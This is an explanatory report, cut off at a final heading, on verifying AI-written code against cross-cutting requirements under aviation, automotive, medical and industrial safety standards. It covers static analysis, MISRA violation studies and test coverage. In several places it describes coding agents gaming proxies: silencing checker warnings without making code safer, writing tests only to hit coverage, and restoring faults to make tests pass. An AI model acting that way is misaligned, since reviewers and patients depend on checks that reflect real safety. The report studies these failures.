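# Verifying AI-generated code against cross-cutting requirements in safety-regulated software

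## What must a safety-regulated project show about its code?

Safety-regulated software controls or monitors equipment that can injure people, such as flight controls, car brakes, infusion pumps and chemical plant shutdown systems. Before such equipment goes into service, its maker must convince someone outside the development team, usually an aviation authority, a certification body or an assessor, that the software does what safety requires. The maker must produce records of what the software must do, how the engineers designed it, which code implements each requirement, and who checked the result, because a working demonstration is not enough.

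The same duty applies when an AI system writes the code. A language model, an AI system trained on text and code that can write and judge both, can produce code much faster than people can review it. That code must also meet requirements that nobody included in the model's instructions. The difficult ones apply to many parts of a program at once, and they are easier to understand after seeing how a requirement normally leads to tested code.

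### From requirement to tested code

Safety requirements start with the machine, because software cannot injure anyone by itself. Discussing IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, the Bielefeld research group RVS writes that software "just sits there" and that only the actions of the hardware running it can be safe or unsafe.

A hypothetical infusion pump pushes a drug through a tube into a patient's vein. Air in the tube can kill, so the pump as a whole must keep air out of the patient. This is a system requirement, and it doesn't mention software. Engineers then divide the job between hardware, such as a sensor that detects bubbles, and software. They require the software to stop the motor within 200 milliseconds of detecting air in the tube. In DO-178C, the aviation standard, this is a high-level requirement. As Umer (2025) explains in *A Practical Implementation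 of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development*, it specifies the intended function and leaves the implementation open.

The engineers also write an architecture specification, which defines the components, what each may do and which may communicate. Within that structure, they break the high-level requirement into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to code from directly. These specify which signal the sensor sends, which function handles it and the order in which that function acts. The code follows, along with tests that check it against the requirements.

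A trace link records the connection between a requirement and the design, code or test that addresses it. Projects keep these links in both directions so that engineers can start from the requirements and find any that lack code or tests. They can also start from the code and find functions that no requirement calls for, which the project must justify or remove.

A trace link's accuracy depends on the person who recorded it, and the link becomes outdated as the code changes. Projects usually keep these links in spreadsheets or requirements tools, separate from the code. *ReqToCode* (Schlathölter, 2026) points out that a developer can delete the function that implements a requirement without the traceability system flagging it. The mismatch between the record and the code then grows until an audit reveals it.

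### Four standards and their common demands

The applicable standard depends on the industry, but the four main ones all grade software by the harm a failure could cause. This grade, generally called an integrity level, determines how much evidence the maker must provide. The standards use different names for it, and those that use letters differ on whether A is the strictest or the least strict grade.

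| Standard | Field | Grades, strictest first | What sets the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Aircraft | Levels A, B, C, D, E | Severity of the failure for the aircraft and the people in it |
| ISO 26262 | Cars | ASIL D, C, B, A | Severity of harm, how often the situation arises, whether the driver can control it |
| IEC 62304 | Medical devices | Classes C, B, A | Worst injury to which the software could contribute |
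| IEC 61508 | Industrial plant | SIL 4, 3, 2, 1 | How much risk the safety function has to remove |

DO-178C is guidance, not law. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US regulator's advice to manufacturers, describes it as one acceptable way to show compliance, but a manufacturer who uses it must follow it in every applicable respect. Umer counts 71 objectives for Level A software, such as that in a flight control computer, 69 for Level B, 62 for Level C and 26 for Level D. Level E software, which has no effect on safety, is exempt from the verification objectives. Requirements must be unambiguous, consistent and verifiable. Verification consists of reviews, analyses and tests, and for Levels A to C the project also reports structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests exercised. People must not verify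 their own work.

All this takes a lot of people. In the flight-control company Umer studied, five to ten developers write the code. Another 22 to 40 specialists, about four for every developer, write requirements, build test environments, run the verification, audit the process, control versions and deal with the authorities.

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles, as Van Eikema Hommes (2012) notes in *Assessment of the ISO 26262 Standard*. Under its software part, engineers specify software safety requirements, design the architecture and units, write the code, run unit and integration tests, and finally check the software against the safety requirements. At ASIL A, requirements in natural language and tests that cover them are enough. At ASIL D, engineers add semi-formal notation and derive further tests from interfaces, environmental conditions and field experience. Key reviews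 at that level also require a reviewer from outside the department that did the work. The current software part is ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), which ISO reconfirmed in 2024. A draft revision of the part on supporting processes, which include change management and confidence in software tools, went to ballot at ISO on 14 October 2026.

For medical devices, IEC 62304 sorts software into class A (no injury possible), class B (non-serious injury) and class C (death or serious injury). The class determines how much planning, design, testing and documentation the manufacturer must produce, according to *What Is IEC 62304?*, a guide from Jama Software, which sells requirements tools. Trace links must connect requirements, architecture, implementation, tests and risk controls, according to *IEC 62304*, a guide from MathWorks, another toolmaker. Risk controls are the measures that keep a hazard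 from hurting the patient, and linking them to tests ties the hazard analysis to the code. The standard contains little about independence and has no clause heading for it. The current text dates from 2006 and was amended in 2015. A draft second edition would merge classes B and C into one of two new levels, as NSF reported in *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), but the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, wrote in July 2026 that publication may slip to 2029.

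IEC 61508 applies directly to plants and machinery and is also the basis for standards in particular sectors. It requires a written specification of the software safety requirements, derived from the safety requirements of the whole system. It also lists techniques for design and verification and grades its recommendations by integrity level. The assessor must be more independent when the stakes are higher, and must belong to a separate organisation for the most dangerous systems. The 61508 Association's (2023) checklist for software assessors has 43 numbered items on the software life cycle alone, 18 of them on design and development.

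The third edition of the software part of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) is near, and voting on it closed on 13 November 2026. It gathers the traceability requirements from the individual phases into one table for the whole life cycle. It also moves the analysis of how software can fail into the architecture phase, so the findings can shape the design. IEC's companion revision of Part 1 adds requirements on levels of independence.

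Manufacturers wanted to use components that other industries had developed under other rules, so the aviation regulators of Europe and the United States had a practical reason to find out how much these standards have in common. EASA and FAA's *Criteria for accepting alternative standards* (2023) reduces the aviation standards for software and electronic hardware to twenty criteria for judging any other standard. *How to consider the Abstraction Layer within the current regulatory framework* (2024) describes how the regulators then tried the criteria on ISO 26262. The trial confirmed that the criteria can be used to judge another standard, but it did not make ISO 26262 acceptable for aircraft.

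The criteria are still the best short statement of what a project has to show. The requirements must be complete and correct, the architecture must be consistent with them and with the safety concerns, and the code must implement both the requirements and the architecture. Verification must cover every requirement, and someone must have looked for functions that no requirement supports. How detailed the trace links must be depends on the level. At every level from A to D, the project must link system requirements to software requirements, and software requirements to the material that verifies them. Only levels A, B and C also require links between requirements and source code. A tool that could insert or miss an error needs either qualification or an independent check of its output.

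Independence means that whoever checks a piece of work did not produce it. The reason EASA and the FAA give is that mistakes are more likely to survive when "the same person or tool" performs a step and then checks it. They expect independent checks of every step at levels A and B. The words "or tool" are relevant now that one language model could write a function and then review it.

### Requirements that bind many components

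Tracing a system requirement through to tested code works well when the requirement concerns one component. If a motor must stop within 200 milliseconds, for example, one person writes the code that stops it, another writes a timed test, and two trace links connect the requirement, code and test.

A cross-cutting requirement binds code in many components and is often stated across several documents. For example, "Log every alarm before it sounds" applies to the air detector, the battery monitor, the door switch and anything else that can raise an alarm, including components that nobody has written yet. Prohibitions are harder to trace, because components comply by not containing certain code. If only one component may drive the sounder, it is hard to say what a trace link for the others should point to.

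These requirements end up scattered partly because the standards call for separate documents. Under DO-178C, as Umer lists them, the high-level requirements go into one set of data and the architecture and low-level requirements into a design description. A third set, the software standards, holds the rules for writing requirements, designs and code. Where a rule is recorded depends on what kind of rule it is and who wrote it. Safety engineers put theirs in the hazard analysis, often before a software design exists. The coding standard may belong to the whole company and be older than the project. Two teams that exchange data write an interface document, which people outside those teams may have no reason to open. Each of these places is sensible, but none is organised to show programmers which requirements apply to the function they are about to write.

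The boundaries between the documents are also unclear. The Johner Institute complains that the IEC 62304 chapter on software requirements includes architectural matters, such as data definitions and databases, and that manufacturers then mix the two in their own documents. It has seen even large corporations keep two versions of the requirements documentation, one for auditors and one for developers, which means that a rule recorded in only one version doesn't reach the readers of the other.

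Some rules are never written down. Jahanian (2025) treats "untold 'negative' requirements" as a distinct problem in the process industry, where a safety requirements specification governs the shutdown systems. The name suggests things that everyone assumed the program must not do but no one documented. He suggests looking for them through exploratory inspection of the finished program, which implies that checking it against the specification would miss them.

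Organizing requirements well helps only to a point. Schlathölter's system puts each requirement into exactly one set, grouped by component, for example, and a requirement relevant to several components goes into a system-level set. This avoids duplicates that become inconsistent, but a programmer working from a component's own set has to know to read the system-level set too.

### The pump and its four rules

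The constructed pump has four rules, each in a different document.

| | Rule | Document |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop the motor within 200 ms of detecting air in the line | Software requirements |
| 2 | Raise an alarm at any stop the user did not order | Hazard analysis |
| 3 | Log every alarm before it sounds | Logging standard |
| 4 | Only the alarm manager may drive the sounder | Architecture specification |

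The alarm manager is the component through which all alarms are supposed to pass. A developer asks a language model for a function that handles air in the line, and the model writes this:

```c
void on_air_detected(void) {
    motor_stop();
    sounder_on();
}
```

The motor stops well within 200 milliseconds, so the function meets rule 1. The sounder goes off for a stop the user did not order, so the function also meets rule 2. It breaks rule 3 because it logs nothing, and rule 4 because it drives the sounder directly.

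### What changes when AI writes the code

The standards would apply in the same way if a tired human had written the same two lines. EASA and the FAA exclude artificial intelligence from their criteria because they say it needs a new kind of "learning assurance", but that exclusion seems meant for products that contain a trained model. Source code written by a language model is ordinary source code, and the natural reading is that every criterion applies to it.

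A coding agent, a language model that writes, runs and edits code over many steps, can produce in an afternoon what used to take a team weeks, but this doesn't by itself speed up the record-keeping. Writing code was never what took the time on a project with four specialists to each programmer. Schlathölter argues that generated code widens the gap between what is in the codebase and what the trace records cover. Keeping those records was already unpopular. In a survey of 55 practitioners that he cites, 80% named cost as the main barrier to traceability. He doesn't measure how much the gap widens, but it is hard to dispute that it does as long as people maintain the links by hand.

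The reasons behind code can also go unrecorded. Suppose a programmer adds a filter that ignores very short sensor readings, which no system requirement mentions. EASA and FAA call behaviour that arises this way during development "emerging functionality". They expect the project to record it as a requirement, with a rationale, and to agree it with the people responsible for the safety assessment. A human who adds the filter usually knows why and can record the reason, but a language model may add one because similar programs tend to have one. The filter might be harmless, or it might hide the small bubbles that matter. Unless somebody notices it and works out a justification, the safety assessment will not cover it.

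A reviewer who doubts human-written code can ask the person who wrote it. This is useful while the work is fresh, but people forget and change jobs. Umer's company has maintained its flight-control software for two decades, and much of the reason for keeping records is that memory does not last that long. Asking a language model is much less useful. If a reviewer asks afterwards why it drove the sounder directly, the model generates an answer from the code and the question, and that answer may not describe what actually produced the code. Asking again may produce a different explanation. Copying a fluent explanation into the design record might even do more harm than leaving the entry blank, because an assessor would at least query a blank.

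## What does static analysis establish, and what does it miss?

A language model's explanation of its own code is weak evidence, so a project team has to examine the code itself. The easiest way to start is static analysis, which checks code without running it, usually against general rules. Static analysis tools work in very different ways, so the meaning of a report with no warnings depends on the tool.

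### Rules about the language

The simplest analysers search for forbidden patterns. Most embedded software is written in C, which leaves many situations undefined. For example, the C standard doesn't specify the result of shifting a 32-bit number by 32 places, and processors give different results. Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill (2018), in *The MISRA C Coding Standard and its Role in the Development*, describe the usual remedy of banning or restricting the risky parts of the language. The best-known set of restrictions is MISRA C, which began in the British motor industry and spread to other industries that write critical software.

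Like a compiler, a checker for these rules first breaks the source text into declarations, statements and expressions, and works out the type of each expression. It then looks for the banned construct. This is enough to enforce a rule that every switch statement must have a default branch. Such rules are decidable, meaning that a tool can always determine whether the code complies. For a decidable rule, a clean report from a correctly configured, fault-free tool means the code complies.

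Other rules depend on what happens when the program runs, and no tool can always settle whether code follows them. Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill (2022), in *Coding Guidelines and Undecidability*, count 37 such rules among the 158 in MISRA C:2012, and use division by zero to show why. Someone with a perfect detector for division by zero could take any program, replace every division in it with a safe version, and add a deliberate division by zero just before the program exits. The detector would then give a warning exactly when the program reaches its exit, so it would also be a perfect test of whether programs finish. That test can't exist, because a programmer could write a program that runs the test on itself and then does the opposite of the test's result.

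When a tool can't determine whether code violates a rule, it can either report nothing and possibly miss a violation, or issue a warning that may be false. MISRA (2020) gives the example of a function that declares a variable without giving it a value, passes its address to a function in another file, and then returns the variable. Whether the variable has a value by then depends on the other file. MISRA warns that the absence of a message does not necessarily mean the code complies.

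A warning also doesn't always mean that the code is faulty. Rule 11.4 restricts converting integers to pointers, which embedded code often has to do to access a hardware register at a fixed address. A project may break the rule if doing so is necessary and safe, and if the programmer can quickly convince a colleague of both. The project then records the exception as a deviation.

### Bug finders

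A data-flow bug finder builds a graph of the order in which statements can run and carries facts along it, such as "this pointer may be null" or "this file is open". Conditions in the code change these facts, so the tool treats a pointer as safe on the branch where a check has shown it isn't null. The tool warns when a statement conflicts with a fact that reaches it, for instance by reading through a pointer that may be null.

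Programmers soon stop reading a tool's warnings if many are false alarms, so toolmakers tend to suppress doubtful ones. In 2018 Bagnara and colleagues observed this in the Clang Static Analyzer, a free tool for C and related languages, whose developers worked hard to avoid false alarms and gave little attention to missed faults. This is reasonable for a tool that programmers run all day, but it means a clean report shows only that the tool found none of the faults it looks for along the paths it followed.

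A 2026 O'Reilly essay cites a test of five static analysis tools on 815 code changes that had contributed to real security vulnerabilities. The tools missed 22% of the changes entirely. In the vulnerable functions, 76% of the warnings were unrelated to the vulnerability, so some of the apparent detections may have been luck.

### Sound analysers

A sound analyser issues a warning whenever it cannot rule out a fault of the kind it checks for. Astrée, an analyser for embedded C programs, does this by computing a range or other set that includes every value a variable could take.

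Suppose a sensor reading on the pump lies between 0 and 255, and the code subtracts 10 and uses the result to pick an entry from a table numbered 0 to 245. The analyser computes that the result lies between −10 and 245, and raises an alarm because the negative values are outside the table. If the programmer makes the code use the table only for readings of 10 or more, the range becomes 0 to 245 and the alarm disappears. The analyser has then proved that the lookup stays within the table for every possible reading, without running the code on any of them.

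Static analysis can raise false alarms. If a program divides by x − y + 1, and x and y are always equal and lie between 0 and 10, the divisor is always 1. A tool that tracks only each variable's range calculates a divisor between −9 and 11. Because that range includes zero, the tool warns of a division by zero that can never happen. Analysers that also track relations between variables avoid many of these alarms but need more computation.

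According to *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012), if the analyser Astrée raises no alarms, or if engineers can show by other means that every alarm is false, they have a proof that the program contains no run-time errors, such as overflows, divisions by zero or accesses outside an array. The proof holds only if the user has given Astrée correct facts about the processor, such as the size of its integers. The method is practical on industrial code, where Astrée reached zero false alarms after a few hours on a standard server.

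### What the tools do well

MISRA considers a tool the easiest, most reliable and most cost-effective way to find violations of most of its guidelines. People checking the code by eye would take far longer and make mistakes. A tool applies all 121 decidable rules of MISRA C:2012 consistently to every line, which matters more when a coding agent has produced ten thousand lines in a day.

Rozenau (2025) reports in *How MISRA C 2025 Is Tackling AI & Rust Challenges* that MISRA holds code from language models to the same standard as handwritten code. It relaxes some advisory rules only for code from deterministic generators such as Simulink, which turns engineering diagrams into C.

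Proving that the code has no run-time errors also supports every other check. If the pump's display code could write past the end of an array, it might overwrite the memory that holds the alarm log. Reading the logging code would then not be enough to establish that the pump logs its alarms.

A simpler static check can help code reviewers more than a powerful one. MISRA C forbids reading a local variable before it has a value, and a sophisticated analyser might prove that tangled code obeys this rule. But reviewers still have to confirm that the value is the right one. Bagnara and colleagues argue that if this takes more than about a minute per variable, the project has complied with the rule's wording but missed its purpose. They prefer a simpler check that accepts only code in which a person can easily see where each variable gets its value.

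### A clean report on the pump function

The infusion pump's `on_air_detected` function, which only calls `motor_stop()` and then `sounder_on()`, can pass all three kinds of analyser if the header files declare those two functions correctly. A MISRA checker finds no forbidden construct. A bug finder has no variables or pointers to follow. A sound analyser finds no arithmetic or array access, so it proves the function free of run-time errors if `motor_stop` and `sounder_on` are also free of them. All three reports are correct, but the function sounds an alarm without logging it and drives the sounder from outside the alarm manager.

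The reports would stay clean even if somebody deleted the call to `motor_stop()`, as long as other code still used that function. The pump would then sound its alarm while pushing air into the patient.

A better algorithm would not help, because the tools have no statement of what this program should do. The same function would be correct in another manufacturer's simpler pump that has no logging standard and lets any component drive the sounder. An analyser that receives only the code must produce the same report for both pumps, so any verdict on whether the function is correct would be wrong for one of them. This would be true even if undecidability were no obstacle and the tools could determine everything a program does.

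MISRA divides its guidelines into rules, which it defines as "independent of any process, design-documentation or functional requirement", and directives, which depend on such things. Directive 3.1 requires all code to be traceable to documented requirements. MathWorks' *Unsupported MISRA C:2012 Guidelines* lists it among the directives that the company's Polyspace analyser doesn't check, because they are outside the tool's scope.

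*A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, a paper on Astrée, explains that failure is hard to define without a formal specification. Astrée therefore checks that the program never performs an undefined or fatal operation, a requirement in every specification for critical software. This makes the tool useful on programs without a formal specification, but it can't find a missing log entry, because omitting one isn't an undefined or fatal operation.

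General rules sometimes flag code that violates a system's architecture, but for an unrelated reason. If the language model had written directly to the sounder's hardware register, MISRA Rule 11.4 would have produced a warning about converting an integer to a pointer. The alarm manager's own code for driving the sounder would have produced the same warning. The easiest way to remove it is to call `sounder_on()`, which satisfies MISRA but still violates the pump's architecture.

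Ordinary software has the same problem. The O'Reilly essay describes a fault in Gson, a widely used Java library for reading data. Gson was supposed to reject data with duplicate keys, but it accepted a duplicate if the first value was null. Years of tests and reviews missed the fault. An AI tool found it after inferring the library's intended behavior from users' issue reports.

The essay estimates that about half of all security faults can't be found without knowing what the code is for. This estimate is shaky because it combines a 2006 book's rough division of faults into coding errors and design flaws with the detection rates of static analysis tools, which measure something else. The Gson fault is better evidence than the estimate, although the essay's author promotes the tool that found it.

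A project can supply the missing information by giving an analyser project-specific dependency rules, writing contracts for a prover, or having a language model read the documents. Each option adds something that people have to get right for that project.

### Counting violations in generated code

Several studies have counted MISRA violations in code from language models. Their numbers are mostly of historical interest because newer models have replaced the ones tested, but they show that a violation count is weak evidence of whether code works.

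Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, asked five free chatbots for C++ programs that compute checksums, which detect corrupted data. The prompt required full compliance with MISRA C++. None of the programs complied, although each was under 70 lines. DeepSeek's program had the fewest violations (13) but failed to compile, and Meta AI's had the most (67). Twelve of the 18 violations in ChatGPT's program came from a single line of test data. ChatGPT corrected one violation when Umer quoted the broken rule and included the relevant function.

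*Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models* (Öztop, 2026), a small student project, tested six AI tools on two tasks in C, three times each. On the harder task, encoding data packets so that they contain no zero bytes, Claude averaged one MISRA violation per program, the lowest count, but only one of its three programs worked. ChatGPT averaged 5.3 violations, and all three of its programs worked. Three attempts are too few to rank the models, but they show that code can have few MISRA violations and still not work.

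About half of the 132 violations on that task were of one advisory rule, that a function should have a single exit. Rozenau reports that MISRA C:2025 had already made this rule optional. A project using that edition could therefore have roughly halved the count without changing any code.

Prompts can also lower the number of violations. *Reducing MISRA violations in LLM-generated code by 83%* tested four models on 26 C++ tasks, with 20 runs for each combination of model and prompt. Short instructions about the rules each model broke most often reduced violations by 44% to 83%. Most programs worked about as well as before, but significantly fewer passed their tests in two combinations of model and prompt.

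### The AWS and AUMOVIO study

*Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) used much more realistic code. The researchers, from Amazon Web Services and the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO, collected over 6,000 functions from AUMOVIO's production software. They held out 822, 574 in C and 248 in C++, and had language models write them from scratch. Each prompt contained the function's signature, documentation and written requirements, and any diagram of its intended behaviour.

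The study tested three versions of the open model Qwen3-32B. One relied on the prompt alone, and the other two were fine-tuned (trained further) on AUMOVIO's code. The study also tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon Nova Pro with prompts alone. None of these was a leading model by the time the study came out.

The scoring used two sets of rules for each language. Coding rules covered checks such as those on pointers, array bounds and error returns, while architecture rules covered layers and interfaces. Automatic checkers searched the text of each function for patterns. The researchers left out every rule that requires following data or calls between functions, because a text search can't check them. The table gives the mean number of violations per function.

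| Who wrote the code | C, coding | C, architecture | C++, coding | C++, architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, prompt only | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 1.31 | 0.84 | 1.81 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned without near-duplicates | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompt only | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 |
| Amazon Nova Pro, prompt only | 1.63 | 1.48 | 2.88 | 0.24 |
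| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

In C, every model's code had fewer violations than the engineers' code, which was already running in production vehicles. The best model's code had half as many coding violations and a quarter as many architecture violations as the engineers'. In C++, however, the engineers' code had a third fewer coding violations than the best model's. The numbers for C++ architecture violations were too small to distinguish most of the results from one another.

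### A better score without safer code

Zinovyeva and colleagues decline to conclude that the models wrote better C than the engineers. They inspected the functions and found that the models added defensive checks everywhere, which reduced the number of violations the checkers reported. Engineers often leave out a check because the calling function has already made it. The checkers analyzed one function at a time, so they counted the missing check as a violation even when the code was safe.

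The pump's logging function could have this problem.

```c
void log_alarm(const alarm_t *a) {
    if (a == NULL) {
        return;
    }
    log_write(a->code, a->time);
}
```

Suppose only the alarm manager calls this function, and it always passes a valid alarm. An engineer might leave out the null check and get a violation, while a model would include the check and score better. It isn't clear that the extra check makes the pump safer. If a later change passed a null pointer, the function would return without logging anything and the alarm would still sound, breaking the pump's logging rule without causing a visible fault. Extra branches also use memory and make it harder to work out how long the code takes to run.

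The researchers suggest that the engineers did better on C++ because the C++ rules depend more on company conventions, which the engineers follow by habit. This is plausible, but the engineers' clear lead was on the coding rules. Conventions should matter most in the architecture rules, where one of the fine-tuned models scored slightly better than the engineers.

The comparison also favoured the models because their prompts included the full rule sets that the checkers used to score the code. The engineers had written their code before the assistant existed.

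The paper's summary is that a pattern-matching stand-in for a standard "can be optimized without being satisfied". This can happen without anyone intending it, because a coding agent that keeps editing until the warnings stop will favour whatever changes stop them, whether or not those changes make the code safer.

The researchers report no compilation or test results, and they did not check whether any function met the requirements in its prompt. A function that checked its inputs carefully but always returned an error might have scored very well. The researchers still recommend such checkers as a quick filter before code goes into the shared codebase, but they say production use needs established analysis tools.

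### What the developers said

Nine AUMOVIO developers tried the assistant for two weeks on their own projects. It offered separate tools to generate code, edit it, and verify it against the rules. Developers could run the verify tool themselves at any time, because the researchers did not want the model that had written the code to decide when to verify it.

The developers rated the assistant 3.89 out of 5 on average. Four used it daily and four rarely. Six of the eight who answered preferred the versions that relied on prompts alone, but some of those versions were also much faster, so speed may explain the preference. The verify tool got four of the ten votes for most-used tool, and the others got three each. A one-vote lead means little with so few people. More interestingly, some developers also ran the verify tool on code they had written themselves.

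In the survey, only one of the nine developers said the generated code always conformed to the rules. Five said it did most of the time, two said sometimes and one said never. They did not trust the code despite its good scores. The researchers did not record how much of the generated code the developers kept or how heavily they edited it first.

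## Why can code pass its tests and still break a requirement?

Static analysis tools lack a statement of what a particular program should do. A test supplies a small part of one by running the code on chosen inputs and comparing the outcome with an expected result. This catches faults that someone reading the code can easily miss. In *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits describes a fix by Claude that stopped a crash in his tool for detecting copied code. Claude's explanation was plausible, but the tool's output was now empty and its existing unit tests failed.

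Those tests helped because they specified the correct output. Often nobody has written such a test for a cross-cutting requirement, and the usual measures of test thoroughness don't show that it is missing.

### Where the expected result comes from

A test oracle is whatever determines whether a test's output is right, such as an assertion in the test, an older version of the program, a reference implementation or a person's judgment. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 33 studies, points out that running more tests samples more of a program's behaviour but doesn't check whether the expected results are correct. The test oracle problem is that somebody has to know the right answers, and most software has no independent source of them.

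A requirements-based test gets its expected result from the requirements. For the infusion pump, a tester reads that the motor must stop within 200 milliseconds of detecting air, and writes a timed test without looking at the code. A tester who works from the code instead sees that `on_air_detected` calls `motor_stop()` and `sounder_on()`, and writes a test that checks for those two calls. Both tests pass. If the programmer had forgotten `motor_stop()`, the timed test would fail, but the second test would check only for `sounder_on()` and still pass.

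Tests derived from code are still good at detecting accidental changes. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which adding generated tests to an automatic repair tool made its repairs break less existing behaviour in 16 of 19 relevant cases. Incomplete repairs became more complete in two cases and less complete in two others. But assertions copied from a faulty program can keep the fault in place. On the pump, such a test would check that `on_air_detected` switches on the sounder directly. If a developer later sent the alarm through the alarm manager, as the architecture requires, the test would fail, and a coding agent told to make all tests pass might put the fault back.

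### What coverage measures

DO-178C requires stricter structural coverage at each higher level. Level C software needs statement coverage, so the tests must run every statement. Level B adds decision coverage, so every decision, such as the one in an `if`, must come out both true and false during testing. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), so the tests must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself.

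Suppose the pump's motor may start only when four conditions hold.

```c
if (door_closed && line_clear && battery_ok && dose_set) {
    motor_start();
}
```

Four conditions have 16 combinations of true and false. One test with all four true is enough for statement coverage, and a second test with any of them false completes decision coverage. Five tests satisfy MC/DC.

| Test | door_closed | line_clear | battery_ok | dose_set | Motor starts? |
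|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | true | yes |
| 2 | false | true | true | true | no |
| 3 | true | false | true | true | no |
| 4 | true | true | false | true | no |
| 5 | true | true | true | false | no |

Tests 2 to 5 each differ from test 1 in one condition, and that difference changes the outcome. A decision with *n* independent conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, so 20 conditions may need only 21 tests, even though they have over a million combinations.

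The extra tests can catch mistakes that decision coverage misses. If the programmer had typed `||` in place of the last `&&`, the motor would start with the door open whenever somebody had set a dose. One test with every condition true and one with every condition false would give full decision coverage, and both would pass, but Test 2 would fail.

Now suppose the hazard analysis also forbids starting the motor during an alarm, but the programmer never read it. The code has no condition for alarms, so the same five tests still give 100% MC/DC. That coverage doesn't require a test that tries to start the motor during an alarm.

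`on_air_detected` is even simpler. It has two statements and no decisions, so a single test that calls it reaches 100% on all three measures. The missing logging code can't lower the score, because coverage is the fraction of existing code that the tests exercise.

Coverage is much better at finding surplus code. Under DO-178C, engineers write tests from the requirements and then measure coverage. If some code never ran, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code is unnecessary. Coverage stops revealing these problems when somebody reads the unexecuted lines and writes tests just to execute them, which is also the easiest way for a coding agent to reach a coverage target.

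*Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (Zrelli, Misson and colleagues, 2025) describes Level B drone software built mostly by generating C from engineering diagrams. All 44 test cases taken from the requirements passed. In a separate run with simulated sensor inputs, the file that chooses the avoidance manoeuvre reached only 62% statement coverage and 39% decision coverage. The code that never ran included support functions that the generator had added, such as one that checks for invalid numbers. The low figures were useful because somebody has to explain or test that code. They would not have shown whether the file lacked a manoeuvre that the requirements call for.

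### Why cross-cutting requirements are the hardest to test

A test checks one run of the program, but a requirement such as "log every alarm before it sounds" applies to every run. Suppose a pump has eight sources of alarms. Eight tests can check the sources one at a time, but a second alarm might sound while the program is still logging the first. Eight sources give 56 ordered pairs. Testing each pair with the log full and not full takes 112 tests, and these leave out restarts, power loss and three alarms at once. If a ninth source is added next year, it will have no tests for this requirement unless its developer knows about it.

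Testers usually divide their work by component, as programmers do. The tester of the air detector looks up the requirements for the air detector, and the logging standard may not be among them. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, lists "changes made in only one of several analogous code paths" among the realistic ways for wrong code to pass a test suite. It presents this as a suspicion to investigate and doesn't count how often it happens. The description fits the pump, where three alarm sources might log correctly and have tests for it while the fourth has neither the logging code nor a test.

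The rule that only the alarm manager may drive the sounder is even harder to test. The pump makes the same noise whichever component switches the sounder on, so a test that observes the pump from outside can't detect a violation. A tester can replace the sounder's driver with a stand-in that records which component called it, but this only checks the components that the test happens to run, and the rule mostly concerns the others.

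### When one model writes the code and the tests

A model that misreads a requirement can put the same misreading into the code and the tests. Suppose the pump's sensor driver waits 100 milliseconds to confirm a bubble before it calls `on_air_detected`, and a model rewrites that function to stop the motor gradually over 150 milliseconds. The model then writes a test that starts timing when the function begins, measures 150 milliseconds and passes. If the safety engineers were counting from the first sensor reading, the motor stops after 250 milliseconds, which is 50 milliseconds too late. The test is correct C, gives full coverage and would pass every time.

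This error comes partly from the documents. The requirement doesn't define "detecting", and the function's name suggests that detection happens when the function is called. Using a different model for the tests might help, but that model, or a person, could easily make the same mistake.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the classic evidence that separately written programs can fail on the same inputs. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities worked separately from one specification, for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than if the failures had been independent, and on two of those inputs, eight versions failed. Some parts of the problem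 were harder than others, and different programmers made mistakes in the same parts.

Different coding agents can also make the same mistake, and tests can miss it. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) re-examined patches from 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. One task was to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable. Python's library accepts only text there, a rule that the task description didn't mention, so the human fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five of the agents' patches left out the conversion, and all 25 passed because the benchmark's test used only a text password. Yu and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, and many agents run on the same few models, so it doesn't measure how strongly errors correlate in general.

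Wu and colleagues made a more direct measurement in an experiment on 449 repair tasks. Language models wrote the patches, and an automatic generator wrote tests for them. The researchers took the patches that passed the generated tests and ran them against the benchmark's own tests, which they had withheld. They then let the models use the generated tests to revise failing patches, and repeated the check.

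| Model | Passed generated tests | Of these, failed withheld tests | Passed after revision | Of these, failed withheld tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 229 | 50 (22%) | 251 | 64 (25%) |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 58 (33%) | 198 | 71 (36%) |

Revision produced more good patches, but it added even more false acceptances. For Claude, the number of patches that passed both sets of tests rose from 179 to 187, while the number that passed only the generated tests rose by 14. For GPT-4o, the increases were nine and 13. Both models are old now, and the experiment can't distinguish shared misreadings from tests that checked too little. Either way, passing a test is weaker evidence once a model has used that test to revise its code.

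### How often wrong patches pass

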